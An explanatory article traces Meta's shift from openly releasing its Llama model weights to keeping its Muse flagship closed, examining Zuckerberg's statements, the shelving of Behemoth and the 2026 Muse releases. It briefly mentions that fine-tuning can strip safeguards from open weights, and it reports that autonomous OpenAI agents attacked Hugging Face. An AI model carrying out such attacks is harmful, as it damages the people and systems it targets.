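# Meta's 2025 retreat from open-sourcing its most capable AI models, and what it does to Meta's safety record

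## What had Meta said and promised about open models before the change?

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. From the summer of 2023 to the spring of 2025 it let almost anyone download its best ones. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, hinted at a change in July 2025, when he wrote that the company would have to choose more carefully what it gave away. Engadget responded the same day with *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* In April 2026 Meta launched a new flagship, Muse Spark, which nobody outside the company can download. Meta kept its best model closed, but on 10 August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough for a laptop, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*.

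Whether Meta broke its word depends on what it had promised. Before the change, Zuckerberg and Meta often discussed openness in essays, interviews and one formal policy, but those statements varied widely in how firmly they committed the company.

### Weights, and who holds them

A trained language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and afterwards they determine how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer, and can also change its behaviour by training it a little further on new examples (fine-tuning). An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer lets anyone download, usually under a licence. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's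 products or a paid interface. Meta's Llama models were open-weight, while the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were closed.

Safety depends on how much the developer can still do after release. Much of what makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests comes from fine-tuning, and people who have the weights can fine-tune it to comply instead. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an episode of his interview podcast from 18 April 2024, Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Zuckerberg, who answered, "That's true," and added that some people acting in bad faith would try to strip out the safeguards.

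### The Llama line, and the quarrel over its licence

Meta came to open release partly by accident. In November 2022 it released Galactica, a science chatbot, and withdrew it after three days of criticism for invented citations and more serious faults. When Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, it required researchers to apply for access and offered no commercial licence. The full model leaked within weeks, and Meta sent takedown requests to the sites that hosted it. According to Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, the leak drew a worried letter from two US senators and a flood of requests from developers who wanted more. After weekly calls among the company's leaders, Zuckerberg made the decision himself, and on 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. Meta released two Llama 3 models in April 2024 and Llama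 3.1 that July. The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks. By November 2024 outsiders had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. Llama 4, the last of the line before the change, appeared in April 2025.

Meta called all of this "open source", and many people who care about that phrase think it had no right to. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, made the original case against it in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate between users or between fields of use. Llama 2's licence did both. Its acceptable use policy ruled out certain purposes, and any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release needed separate permission from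 Meta. (The clause did not apply to a start-up that grew past that mark later.) The Initiative described what Meta was offering as "resources available to some users under some conditions".

People read the 700-million clause differently. Fortune (2023) took it as a way to lock out rivals. Zuckerberg told Patel that he wanted the big cloud companies to use Llama, but to discuss sharing revenue with Meta before reselling it. Meta kept the clause, which appears again in its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, and added others. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* lists the exclusion of people in the European Union among its complaints. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also withholds rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) based on where a user lives or has its head office. Meta did not publish its training data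 either, so nobody outside the company could rebuild a Llama model from scratch.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, dismissed this criticism. He told Goldman that only a handful of low-performing models would meet the strict definition, and compared his critics to people who insist that vinyl is the only true way to hear music. Google and Microsoft had by then switched to the more accurate phrase "open weights". The dispute matters for developers and for honest labelling, but it has little bearing on safety, because a licence that restrains companies with lawyers does little to restrain a fraudster who already has the file.

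### The essay of July 2024

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for open models in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. His argument was at least as much about business as about morality.

One of Zuckerberg's reasons for releasing Llama openly was competition. He had spent a decade building apps for phones whose rules Apple and Google set, and he resented it. He wanted Meta always to have access to the best technology without relying on a competitor's closed system, and giving Llama away would help make it the standard that other people built on. He also argued that Meta would lose little by doing so, because the field was so competitive that publishing one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" over the next best. And unlike OpenAI or Google, Meta did not depend on selling access to its models, so free release did not undercut its revenue. But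 Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that the policy was "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds.

Zuckerberg made the cost argument most clearly in the Patel interview three months earlier. Meta had once published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres through the Open Compute Project. The industry standardised on them, suppliers increased production and prices fell, which Zuckerberg estimated had saved Meta billions of dollars. He hoped for something similar with Llama. If Meta spent tens of billions of dollars or more on AI, and outsiders found a way to run the models 10 per cent more efficiently, the saving alone might justify giving the models away.

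He went further than most of his peers on safety, writing in the essay that open source AI "will be safer than the alternatives". He argued, roughly, that if everyone has access to models of a similar generation, whoever has more computing power to run them has the advantage. Governments and large institutions have more of it than criminals do, so they can keep criminals in check. He had told Patel that someone who travelled back two years with today's knowledge of software flaws could break into almost any system, and that a lone holder of a much stronger AI would be in that position. Fixes to open source software spread widely, and he expected the same of open AI. He said that what kept him up at night was an untrustworthy actor with an AI far ahead of everyone else's.

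I think Patel found the weak point here in the interview. The argument depends on defence getting easier as defenders get more computing power. That is plausible for software, where a stronger AI can find the holes before a weaker one exploits them. It is much less obvious for a biological weapon, where a defender has to develop and distribute a vaccine while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Zuckerberg did not claim otherwise. "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," he said, and he mentioned leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training as one possible measure. Some of his friends were uneasy too. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who now funds AI safety work, told Goldman that he did not object to open models as such, but did not think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

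Nearly every step of the argument also depends on a condition. Publishing a model gives little away as long as rivals have one just as good, and it doesn't reduce Meta's revenue as long as Meta doesn't sell the model. A reader in 2024 could have worked out from the essay what kinds of events might lead its author to stop publishing models.

### What Zuckerberg had already declined to promise

Zuckerberg had been saying for months that Meta's commitment to open source was conditional. On 18 January 2024 he announced a long-term goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) and open-sourcing it, according to the Blue Mountain Eagle's *Mark Zuckerberg aims to compete with ChatGPT with latest move*. In an interview with the technology site The Verge the same day, he said Meta would generally lean towards open source for "as long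 as it makes sense and is the safe and responsible thing". He added, in a remark quoted the next day in Beebom's *Meta is Working to Achieve AGI*, that "you don't want to be locked into doing something because you said you would".

Zuckerberg was just as plain on 18 April 2024, the day the first Llama 3 models came out. "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do," he told Patel. He said Meta would not open-source a model if the model changed in kind and Meta felt that releasing it was "not responsible". When Patel asked what sort of change he meant, Zuckerberg said that was hard to answer in the abstract, but the test would be whether Meta could mitigate a bad behaviour once it had appeared. He said he was optimistic for the foreseeable future.

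His second reservation was commercial, and it has attracted less notice. Patel asked whether Meta would still give away a model that had cost $10 billion, assuming it was perfectly safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," said Zuckerberg. He explained that Meta had always published its infrastructure but kept its products, such as the code for Instagram, to itself. If the model became more of the product, releasing it would be "a trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think the company was in that position yet.

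In The Verge's *Q&A*, published the same day, the interviewer asked whether Meta might one day close a model to win. Zuckerberg replied, "We lean toward wanting to open-source all of this," but said the company could not decide whether to release a particular model until it had finished training and gone through safety checks. He doubted that anything due in the next year would come near the more existential risks, so he believed Meta would be able to release what it had. He was less sure about image generation, especially in an election year.

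Meta's researchers were already holding some things back. Joëlle Pineau, who led AI research at the company, said in June 2024 in Computer Weekly's *Executive interview* that her group had released Chameleon, a model for text and images, without its ability to make images, because "we felt the safety measures are not mature enough". The group had also published a description of a voice model but withheld the model itself, because it needed only a few seconds of recording to imitate a person well enough to mislead. Zuckerberg's statement to investors in July 2025, quoted by Engadget, that Meta had never open-sourced everything was therefore true. But it was slightly flattering, because Pineau's examples were an image generator and a voice cloner, not the company's leading language model.

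### The sentence in the framework

Towards the end of the April interview, Patel said he wished Meta, like other developers, had a written rule naming the findings that would stop a release. Zuckerberg called that a fair point, though he preferred to talk about harms he was already seeing, such as fraud and violence. A month later, in May 2024, Meta and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Meta published the policy those commitments called for on 3 February 2025, and in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) it presented the policy as fulfilling them.

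In the transparency section of its safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) wrote, "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". This is the closest Meta came to writing open release into a formal safety document, but it is a statement of intent, and the next sentence states only a plan for model cards and research papers. The framework is firmer about dangerous models. It says Meta "will stop development" of a model that reaches the highest risk level and that it cannot make safer, and "will not release" one at the level below.

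The rest of the document makes the sentence even less binding. The intention applies "in line with the processes set out in this Framework", and under those processes a leadership team approves each release or sends the model back for more work. The appendix defines "release" to include "closed deployment", where a model runs inside Meta or its products and outside partners have no direct access; "limited release" to a few trusted partners; and "full release" for open research and development. Meta probably wouldn't have included a closed option if it had meant to commit itself to open weights. It also described the document as a first version that it expected to revise.

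### Belief, intention and promise

People often confuse statements of belief, statements of intention and promises. A statement of belief describes how the world is or will be. It can turn out false, but the speaker doesn't break it by acting differently. A statement of intention describes what the speaker plans to do. If the plan was real at the time, the speaker may change it later without having lied. A promise entitles other people to hold the speaker to it, even if the speaker has a change of mind.

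The table below sorts Meta's statements. The third row's line from a company post comes from Geek News Central's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That ‘Open Source AI’ Is The Path Forward* (2024).

| Statement | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of building and open-sourcing AGI (Zuckerberg, 18 January 2024) | Intention, hedged the same day | Proof that he had no such plan |
| Open source "will be safer than the alternatives" (essay, 23 July 2024) | Belief | Evidence that open models lead to more harm |
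| "Meta is committed to openly accessible AI" (company post, 23 July 2024) | Intention, in the language of a promise | Very little, since it names no model |
| "We lean toward wanting to open-source all of this" (18 April 2024) | Intention, and a weak one | Proof that he leaned the other way |
| "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing" (18 April 2024) | Refusal to promise | An earlier promise to release everything |
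| "then we won't", if release seems irresponsible (18 April 2024) | At most a conditional promise | A release that Meta itself thought irresponsible |
| "we intend to continue to openly release models" (framework, 3 February 2025) | Intention | Proof that Meta had already decided otherwise |
| Meta "will not release" a model above a set level of risk (framework, 3 February 2025) | Promise | The release of such a model |

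The only straightforward promise, in the last row, is to withhold rather than release. I found nothing in these statements that obliged Meta to publish the weights of any future model. The licences did bind Meta, but each covered only the models Meta had already released under it.

Complaints about the later change still have some basis. A chief executive who repeats an intention for two years expects people to act on it, and developers did. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated for Goldman in 2024 that more than 90 per cent of the open models then in use derived from Llama. Developers who had built on Llama could reasonably feel let down when future open releases became uncertain. They can complain that Meta disappointed an expectation it had worked hard to create, but that is a different charge from breaking a commitment and needs different evidence.

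The stricter charge requires a breachable commitment, meaning a promise specific enough, and far enough within the developer's control, that outsiders could show the developer had broken it. In practice, the promise has to name an act and a date or condition that people outside the company can check. Meta made such a promise at Seoul when it agreed to state publicly which risks it would consider intolerable. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out that Meta had therefore not published its framework purely by choice, and gave it credit for delivering before the next summit, in France. If Meta had published nothing by then, anyone could have seen the failure. Meta's statement that it was "committed to openly accessible AI" does not qualify, because Meta could close its best model, publish a smaller one and still say it was committed.

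## What happened to Behemoth and to Meta's open-source policy in 2025?

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model so far, and suggested it would publish the weights once training ended. It has not published them. Over the following months Zuckerberg grew more guarded about open source, and by December reporters were hearing that Meta's next flagship might be closed. Meta said little about this on the record, and much of the detail comes from newspapers citing unnamed sources. The common claim that Meta cancelled Behemoth is largely an inference.

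### The model Meta previewed in April

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick for download and previewed a third model in the family, Behemoth. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, of which 288 billion were active.

A parameter here means the same thing as a weight. Meta's earlier Llama models used every parameter to process every piece of text. Llama 4 uses a design called mixture of experts, in which much of the network is divided into parallel blocks, called experts. A small routing component sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. In Maverick, each token goes to one expert that all tokens share and to one of 128 others, so the model uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters, about 4 per cent, on any given token. Those 17 billion are called its active parameters.

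The number of active parameters largely determines how much computing each word takes. The total number determines how much memory the model needs, because the machine has to hold all the parameters even though it uses few at a time. Scout, with 109 billion, fits on a single high-end Nvidia chip after compression, and Maverick fits on one server. Behemoth has about five times as many parameters as Maverick, so it would probably need several such servers. Few people who download open models own that much hardware. Zuckerberg raised this point in July.

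Meta described Behemoth as a teacher for its smaller models. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token and is corrected using the token that actually came next. In distillation, the smaller model also learns from the larger one's estimate of how likely each possible token was, which carries more information than the single right answer. Running a two-trillion-parameter model over a whole training set just to collect those estimates would take a great deal of computation. Meta collected most of them during Behemoth's own training and ran Behemoth separately only on the data it had added for the smaller model. Meta credited this method with "substantial quality improvements" in Maverick.

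A teacher model can help train smaller models without being released. By April, Meta and everyone who downloaded Maverick had already got some value from Behemoth, regardless of what Meta later did with its weights.

Meta wrote that it was "not yet releasing Llama 4 Behemoth as it is still training". "Not yet" implied a later release, and unfinished training was the only obstacle Meta mentioned, so a developer reading this in April would reasonably have expected to download Behemoth at some point. But Meta gave no date and set no condition that an outsider could check, so this was at most a statement of intention.

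Meta also wrote in the announcement that fine-tuning a model of that size was "a significant challenge" and had forced it to overhaul its methods, though it presented these problems as solved. It had discarded 95 per cent of its fine-tuning examples to concentrate on the best ones, compared with about half for the smaller models.

### How people received Llama 4

Meta's main claim was that Behemoth beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several mathematics and science benchmarks. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the early version of Behemoth trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Meta's claim may well have been accurate, since it covered only "non-reasoning models",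 but competitors had already released better models when Meta previewed its strongest one, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had open weights.

Maverick, which people could use, caused more controversy. Meta advertised its score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Maverick ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the ranked version was a variant that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the one it offered for download. AI researchers accused the company of trying to manipulate the ranking. Meta had disclosed in its announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", though a reader could easily miss the phrase.

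Other critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmark questions, which would inflate its scores. *Life After Llama*, a later DeepLearning.AI article, mentions this only as an allegation.

Later assessments were also negative. In August, an analyst named Newman told Fortune (2025) that the Llama models had "seemingly stalled" while OpenAI, xAI and Google kept improving theirs. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, later called Llama 4 "deeply disappointing" and Llama 3 the most competitive model Meta had made. Zuckerberg was also disappointed, according to *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech* (Wagner and Griffin, 2025), a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times carried in December.

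### A delay in May and a new division in June

In mid-May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth. Nusca (2025) summarised the story for Fortune in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*. Meta had first moved the release to June, and now expected it in the "fall or later", because its engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Senior executives blamed the team behind Llama 4, and some people in the company had begun to worry about where its multibillion-dollar spending on AI was going. Meta did not comment, so this account rests on the Journal's reporting from inside the company. Meta had never announced a release date, so the model was late only by an internal schedule.

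The reason in this account was the model's quality. Nothing in it suggests that Meta thought Behemoth was too dangerous to publish or had lost interest in open weights. Nusca thought Meta might release a less capable version sooner, and he pointed out that OpenAI and other rivals had run into similar limits with their flagship models.

On 30 June, Zuckerberg moved all of Meta's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. Wang had run the data-labelling company Scale AI and joined Meta as its first chief AI officer, as part of a $14.3 billion deal in which Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale. Zuckerberg also hired Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, to lead AI products and applied research, and named eleven researchers whom Meta had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These details come from a leaked memo by Zuckerberg, which Fortune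 obtained and quoted at length in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025). Zuckerberg described the same structure in public a month later.

Zuckerberg wrote in that memo that the division would include "a new lab focused on developing the next generation of our models", so the new recruits would be starting on a successor to Behemoth. Behemoth belonged to the Llama 4 team, and if the Journal was right, senior executives already faulted that team for its work. Siegler wrote in a July commentary, *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, that many of the people who had begun Llama 4 had by then left Meta.

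### The report of 14 July

Two weeks after Zuckerberg's memo, Eli Tan reported in the New York Times that the new division's leaders were considering a bigger change. A small group including Wang had talked the week before about abandoning Behemoth "in favor of developing a closed model", according to the article's opening paragraphs, which are reproduced in OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*. Tan cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Siegler noted that Kalley Huang of The Information had backed up the story.

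Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model* gives a fuller but third-hand summary of Tan's report, taken from Investing.com. According to that summary, Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. After Zuckerberg announced the new division, the teams working on Behemoth stopped running new tests on it. The leaders' discussions were preliminary and they had decided nothing. Any change would need Zuckerberg's approval.

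Meta's decision about whether to abandon Behemoth was separate from its decision about whether to release its next flagship openly. It could drop Behemoth because it was weak and still publish the replacement, or finish Behemoth and keep it closed. Nobody outside Meta could download Behemoth, although Tan and many others called it Meta's most powerful open source model. It was "open" only in that people expected Meta to release it. Abandoning it would have disappointed them but, contrary to many retellings, would not have taken away anything developers already had. Meta's policy would have changed only if it had decided to keep the next flagship closed.

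Siegler quotes a Meta spokesperson's reply that "our position on open source AI is unchanged". The spokesperson said Meta planned to keep releasing leading open source models, but that it had not released everything in the past and expected to keep training "a mix of open and closed models".

Meta's on-the-record statement contradicts little of the report. The spokesperson did not deny that the conversation had taken place and, in the words Siegler quotes, did not mention Behemoth. Like Meta's earlier talk of being committed to openness, the reply left room for a closed flagship. Siegler dismissed the statement, writing that a closed flagship would be a massive change from the strategy Zuckerberg had set out a year earlier, though he also thought it might be the right move. In July 2025 he expected Meta to end up keeping its most advanced models closed and selectively opening older and smaller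 ones, which was a good guess.

Siegler also wondered whether someone inside Meta had leaked the story to make a closed model harder to choose. He offered no evidence, but his caution is fair, because people who talk to reporters anonymously about an unsettled argument may be trying to influence the outcome.

### The memo of 30 July

Zuckerberg addressed the question himself on 30 July in a short public memo, *Personal Superintelligence*. Most of it describes his hope that everyone will have a highly capable AI to help with their personal goals. Near the end, he mentions open source for the only time. He wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible, but that it "will raise novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to work hard to reduce the risks and be "careful about what we choose to open source". He then returned to the aim of empowering people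 as much as possible.

The word "choose" implies that Meta would decide model by model whether to publish. Zuckerberg had already said this in interviews in 2024, but it was much less enthusiastic about open source than his July 2024 essay.

He had also changed what he wanted to share. His essay a year earlier was about giving people models, but in the memo he wrote about sharing the benefits of superintelligence, and about Meta's ability "to deliver new technology to billions of people across our products". Someone who uses a closed model through WhatsApp gets that kind of benefit, so Meta could bring "personal superintelligence to everyone", as the memo promises, without publishing any weights.

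Zuckerberg's safety concern was about future models. He told investors that day that he defined superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", and that he thought it was now in sight, so by his own account it did not yet exist. His warning therefore gives no reason to have withheld Behemoth, which according to press accounts was not good enough. He did not say how close to superintelligence a model would have to be before Meta kept it closed, and he did not refer to the risk levels in Meta's February framework.

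Journalists mostly read the memo as a signal of a change in policy. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) suggested that the pursuit of superintelligence could lead Meta to play down open source. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the day "a critical pivot", after an approach that had started to look misguided. These inferences were reasonable, but a few reports read too much into the sentence. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, wrote that one of the risks Zuckerberg had in mind was that AI could become a force for "replacing large swaths of society". Zuckerberg used that phrase in a later paragraph, about what people might use the technology for, and did not connect it with open weights.

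### What Zuckerberg told investors the same day

On the earnings call later that day, Douglas Anmuth of JPMorgan asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking on open source had changed now that he was pursuing superintelligence and wanted a return on an enormous investment. Zuckerberg's full answer, in the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), is more informative than the memo.

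"I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this," Zuckerberg said. He expected Meta to keep producing and sharing "leading open source models" and to withhold some of its work, as it always had. He also said some models were becoming so large that they were "just not practical for a lot of other people to use", and Meta would have to consider whether sharing one was useful or was "really just primarily helping competitors". As the field approached real superintelligence, he said, different safety concerns would arise, and Meta needed to take them very seriously.

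The memo had contained only the safety concern. On the call he put size and competition first.

Size and competition are connected in this argument, because if hardly anyone can run a two-trillion-parameter model, those who can are mostly large organisations, including some of Meta's rivals. But the argument is incomplete, because small developers do not need to own the machines. In April Meta had said that Scout and Maverick would be available through the main cloud platforms, and a cloud company could have rented out Behemoth in the same way. Engadget compared Zuckerberg's answer with his 2024 essay, in which he had played down the risk of giving rivals an advantage, and called the answer "notably different". That seems right, because he still held that Meta would publish some models and not others, but gave up one of his reasons for publishing the best ones.

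Together, the memo and the call commit Meta to very little. Zuckerberg said he expected the company to keep publishing models and to be a leader in open source, but he didn't promise either. A "leading" open source model could be one of the best models in the world, or only one of the best that anyone can download. In the second sense, Meta could lead in open source while keeping all its strongest models to itself.

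Neither statement settled whether Meta's best model would be open or gave a test for deciding. Zuckerberg also did not announce what would happen to Behemoth. In his prepared remarks on the call, he reported good progress towards Llama 4.1 and 4.2 and said that Meta was working in parallel on a next generation of models to "push the frontier in the next year or so". He did not mention Behemoth there or in his answer to Anmuth. The omission is conspicuous because in April Meta had placed the model among the smartest in the world.

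### Another reorganisation, and a model called Avocado

In August Meta split the two-month-old division into four groups. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*, relying on Bloomberg's account of an internal memo, described this as the latest in a string of restructurings over six months. Wang took direct charge of TBD Lab (short for "to be determined"), the group now responsible for Meta's large language models, including Llama. The New York Times had reported that he took part in the July discussion of a closed model, and Wagner and Griffin later reported that he favoured closed models.

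By then, the technology site Notebookcheck was reporting that Meta had "abandoned" Behemoth after disappointing tests and started over under Wang's team. It also reported that Meta's leaders had looked into licensing other companies' models and were debating whether the next flagship model should be closed.

Zuckerberg had meanwhile almost stopped talking about Llama. He gave it a whole section of his opening remarks on the January earnings call but named it only once on the October call, according to *From Llamas to Avocados*, a CNBC report of 9 December (Vanian, 2025; the passage appears in Newsio's 2025 reprint). Anyone can check this against the transcripts, so it is better evidence of a change in emphasis than most of what the anonymous sources offered. *From Llamas to Avocados* also reported that Chris Cox, the chief product officer, no longer oversaw Meta's AI work, and that TBD Lab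 was building a new frontier model codenamed Avocado, which "could be proprietary".

The next day, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025), also based on anonymous sources, described Zuckerberg as moving the company towards a model that customers would pay to use. It said Avocado "may be launched as a 'closed' model", to which Meta could sell access, as Google and OpenAI did with theirs. CNBC expected Avocado in the first quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg expected it in the spring. Both outlets reported a closed release only as a possibility.

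Meta disputed only the reported schedule. According to eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source*, a spokesperson told CNBC that model training was "going according to plan", with "no meaningful timing changes". In January 2026 Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said at Davos that the new lab had delivered its first models for internal use and that they were already "very good", though far from finished. He would not confirm which models he meant, according to Storyboard18's *Meta’s new AI lab delivers first internal models* (2026). Meta had therefore publicly acknowledged that new models were coming, but the name Avocado and the possibility of a closed release still came from unnamed sources. Meta confirmed the latter in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

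### Whether Meta ever said it had cancelled Behemoth

Meta does not appear to have confirmed publicly that it cancelled Behemoth. The closest thing to a confirmation is in Notebookcheck, which says flatly that Meta had abandoned the model but includes no statement from the company. Other writers are more careful. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical paper from January with almost the same title as Meta's announcement, describes Behemoth only as a model that Meta had previewed and that was still in training when Scout and Maverick came out. As late as April 2026, The Next Web (2026) wrote that Meta had repeatedly postponed it. Meta's announcement listed Behemoth as "still training" in June 2026, though that proves little, since companies rarely correct old blog posts.

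Still, there is strong circumstantial evidence that Meta gave up on Behemoth. The teams reportedly stopped testing it in the summer of 2025, and Meta then built a new model under new leadership. By February 2026, Meta seems to have been using Behemoth internally as a point of comparison. The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* relays a report in The Information about a memo that described Avocado as ten times as efficient as Maverick and a hundred times as efficient as Behemoth. If those figures are even roughly right, Meta had little reason to return to the older model.

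"Shelved" is therefore a fair word for what happened to Behemoth, while "cancelled" implies an announcement that Meta seems never to have made. Dropping a disappointing model that it had never promised to release does not show that Meta would refuse to publish a good one. Better evidence for a change of policy is what Zuckerberg said on 30 July about competitors and safety, and above all the terms on which Meta released its next model.

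## Which Meta models have been closed and which open since then?

Meta released nine language models under a new name, Muse, between April and early November 2026. The whole line was closed until August, when Meta published the weights of a small model. It published the weights of a very large one in October. The other seven remain closed, including Meta's most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which people can use only through paid services.

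### Nine language models in seven months

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April and described it in *Introducing Muse Spark* as the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. RTTNews' *Meta Unveils Muse Spark AI Model To Compete In Generative AI Space* reported that Spark would be proprietary at first, that open source versions might follow, and that Meta planned to sell access to selected outside developers.

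| Release | Date in 2026 | Access | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed | Not stated |
| Muse Image and Muse Video | Week of 9 July | Closed | Not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Closed | Not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By 5 August | Closed, though Meta later opened a version of it | Probably 816 billion |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open | 30 billion |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Closed | Not stated |
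| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed | Not stated |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open | 816 billion, of which 42 billion active |
| Muse Ember | 9 November | Closed | Not stated |

Most of the dates come from Meta's own posts. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* says Muse Image launched "this week", and Meta introduced Muse Video alongside it. Meta's developer site, *Muse Spark*, also lists a speech model, Muse Voice Transcribe, without a date. LLM Reference's directory page *Muse Models by AI at Meta*, last updated on 10 November, lists only Glimmer and Spark Open as open-weight releases.

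Muse Glimmer is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters on every token. At the usual two bytes per parameter it would need about 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta's engineers compressed it to under 20, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). That is small enough for a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta's model card, which the developer arpecious reproduces in *Optime 30B*, describes Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, and a distilled model can be much weaker than its teacher. Some reports made the release sound bigger than it was, including Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026), which called Glimmer "nearly identical to Muse Spark".

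Muse Ember, the newest release, shows that Meta doesn't automatically open its small models. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) calls it the smallest of the Muse models. Meta built it for cheap, repetitive work such as extracting data from documents, trained it with the help of Muse Wonder Full, and charges $0.10 per million input tokens. So Meta has used large Muse models to train smaller ones, much as it used Behemoth, and has given away one of those smaller models while charging for Muse Ember.

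The closed models also differ in who can use them. Developers could use Muse Wonder from its first day through Meta's paid interface or Muse Code, Meta's coding product. Meta said in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that it offered Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers.

### The case for wide distribution

On the day Glimmer came out, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Much of it is about jobs, data centres and personal assistants, but its underlying argument is about who should have access to superintelligence.

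Zuckerberg argues that because people want conflicting things, any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. It therefore could not be benevolent to everyone, however skilfully its makers had trained it. For this reason, he treats most of the dangers of AI as balance-of-power problems. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, as he did in his 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He concludes that the safest course is to distribute superintelligence broadly.

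The problem Patel raised then about biological weapons remains. Zuckerberg responds in the essay that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done serious damage with them. He asks for humility because there are so few precedents. But the record of those decades is weak evidence of what happens when a model can supply expertise that used to be scarce.

He had better evidence on cybersecurity. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had recently relied on open models while handling a security incident. Adnkronos' *Meta* reports that autonomous OpenAI agents had attacked the site, and that Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because American models were too restricted for security work. In this case a defender did need a model that its developer could not limit remotely, but it is a single case, and a closed developer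 could have met the need by giving trusted defenders fuller access.

The essay is much less clear about weights than about distribution. Zuckerberg mostly promises people access, through free versions for billions of users and an auction that sets the price of extra computing. Meta can provide all of that with closed models, since people don't need the weights of a superintelligent lawyer to use one in court. But he also warns against leaving the power of superintelligence with a few businesses, and a company that keeps the weights of its best model to itself is one of those businesses, even if everybody can use the model.

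The critic Jeremy Daly makes a related objection in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, under the heading "A terminal to the king's computer". He thinks Zuckerberg offers a false choice between an elite that hoards superintelligence and a Meta that hands it out, because governments could also require independent audits or make companies liable for harm. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500 Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* is harsher and treats the essay as a defence of Meta's own practices. Meta's self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check exactly what the company promised to give away.

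One passage in the essay also fits a partly closed policy rather well. Zuckerberg says again that he expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers, and adds that "in some cases they'll have more advanced models as well". He wants developers to share unfinished models with the government so that its engineers can fix weaknesses before release. Under both ideas, some people would have stronger models than the public for a while. But he rejects withholding capabilities as a long-term answer.

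### How far the position moved from the 2025 memo

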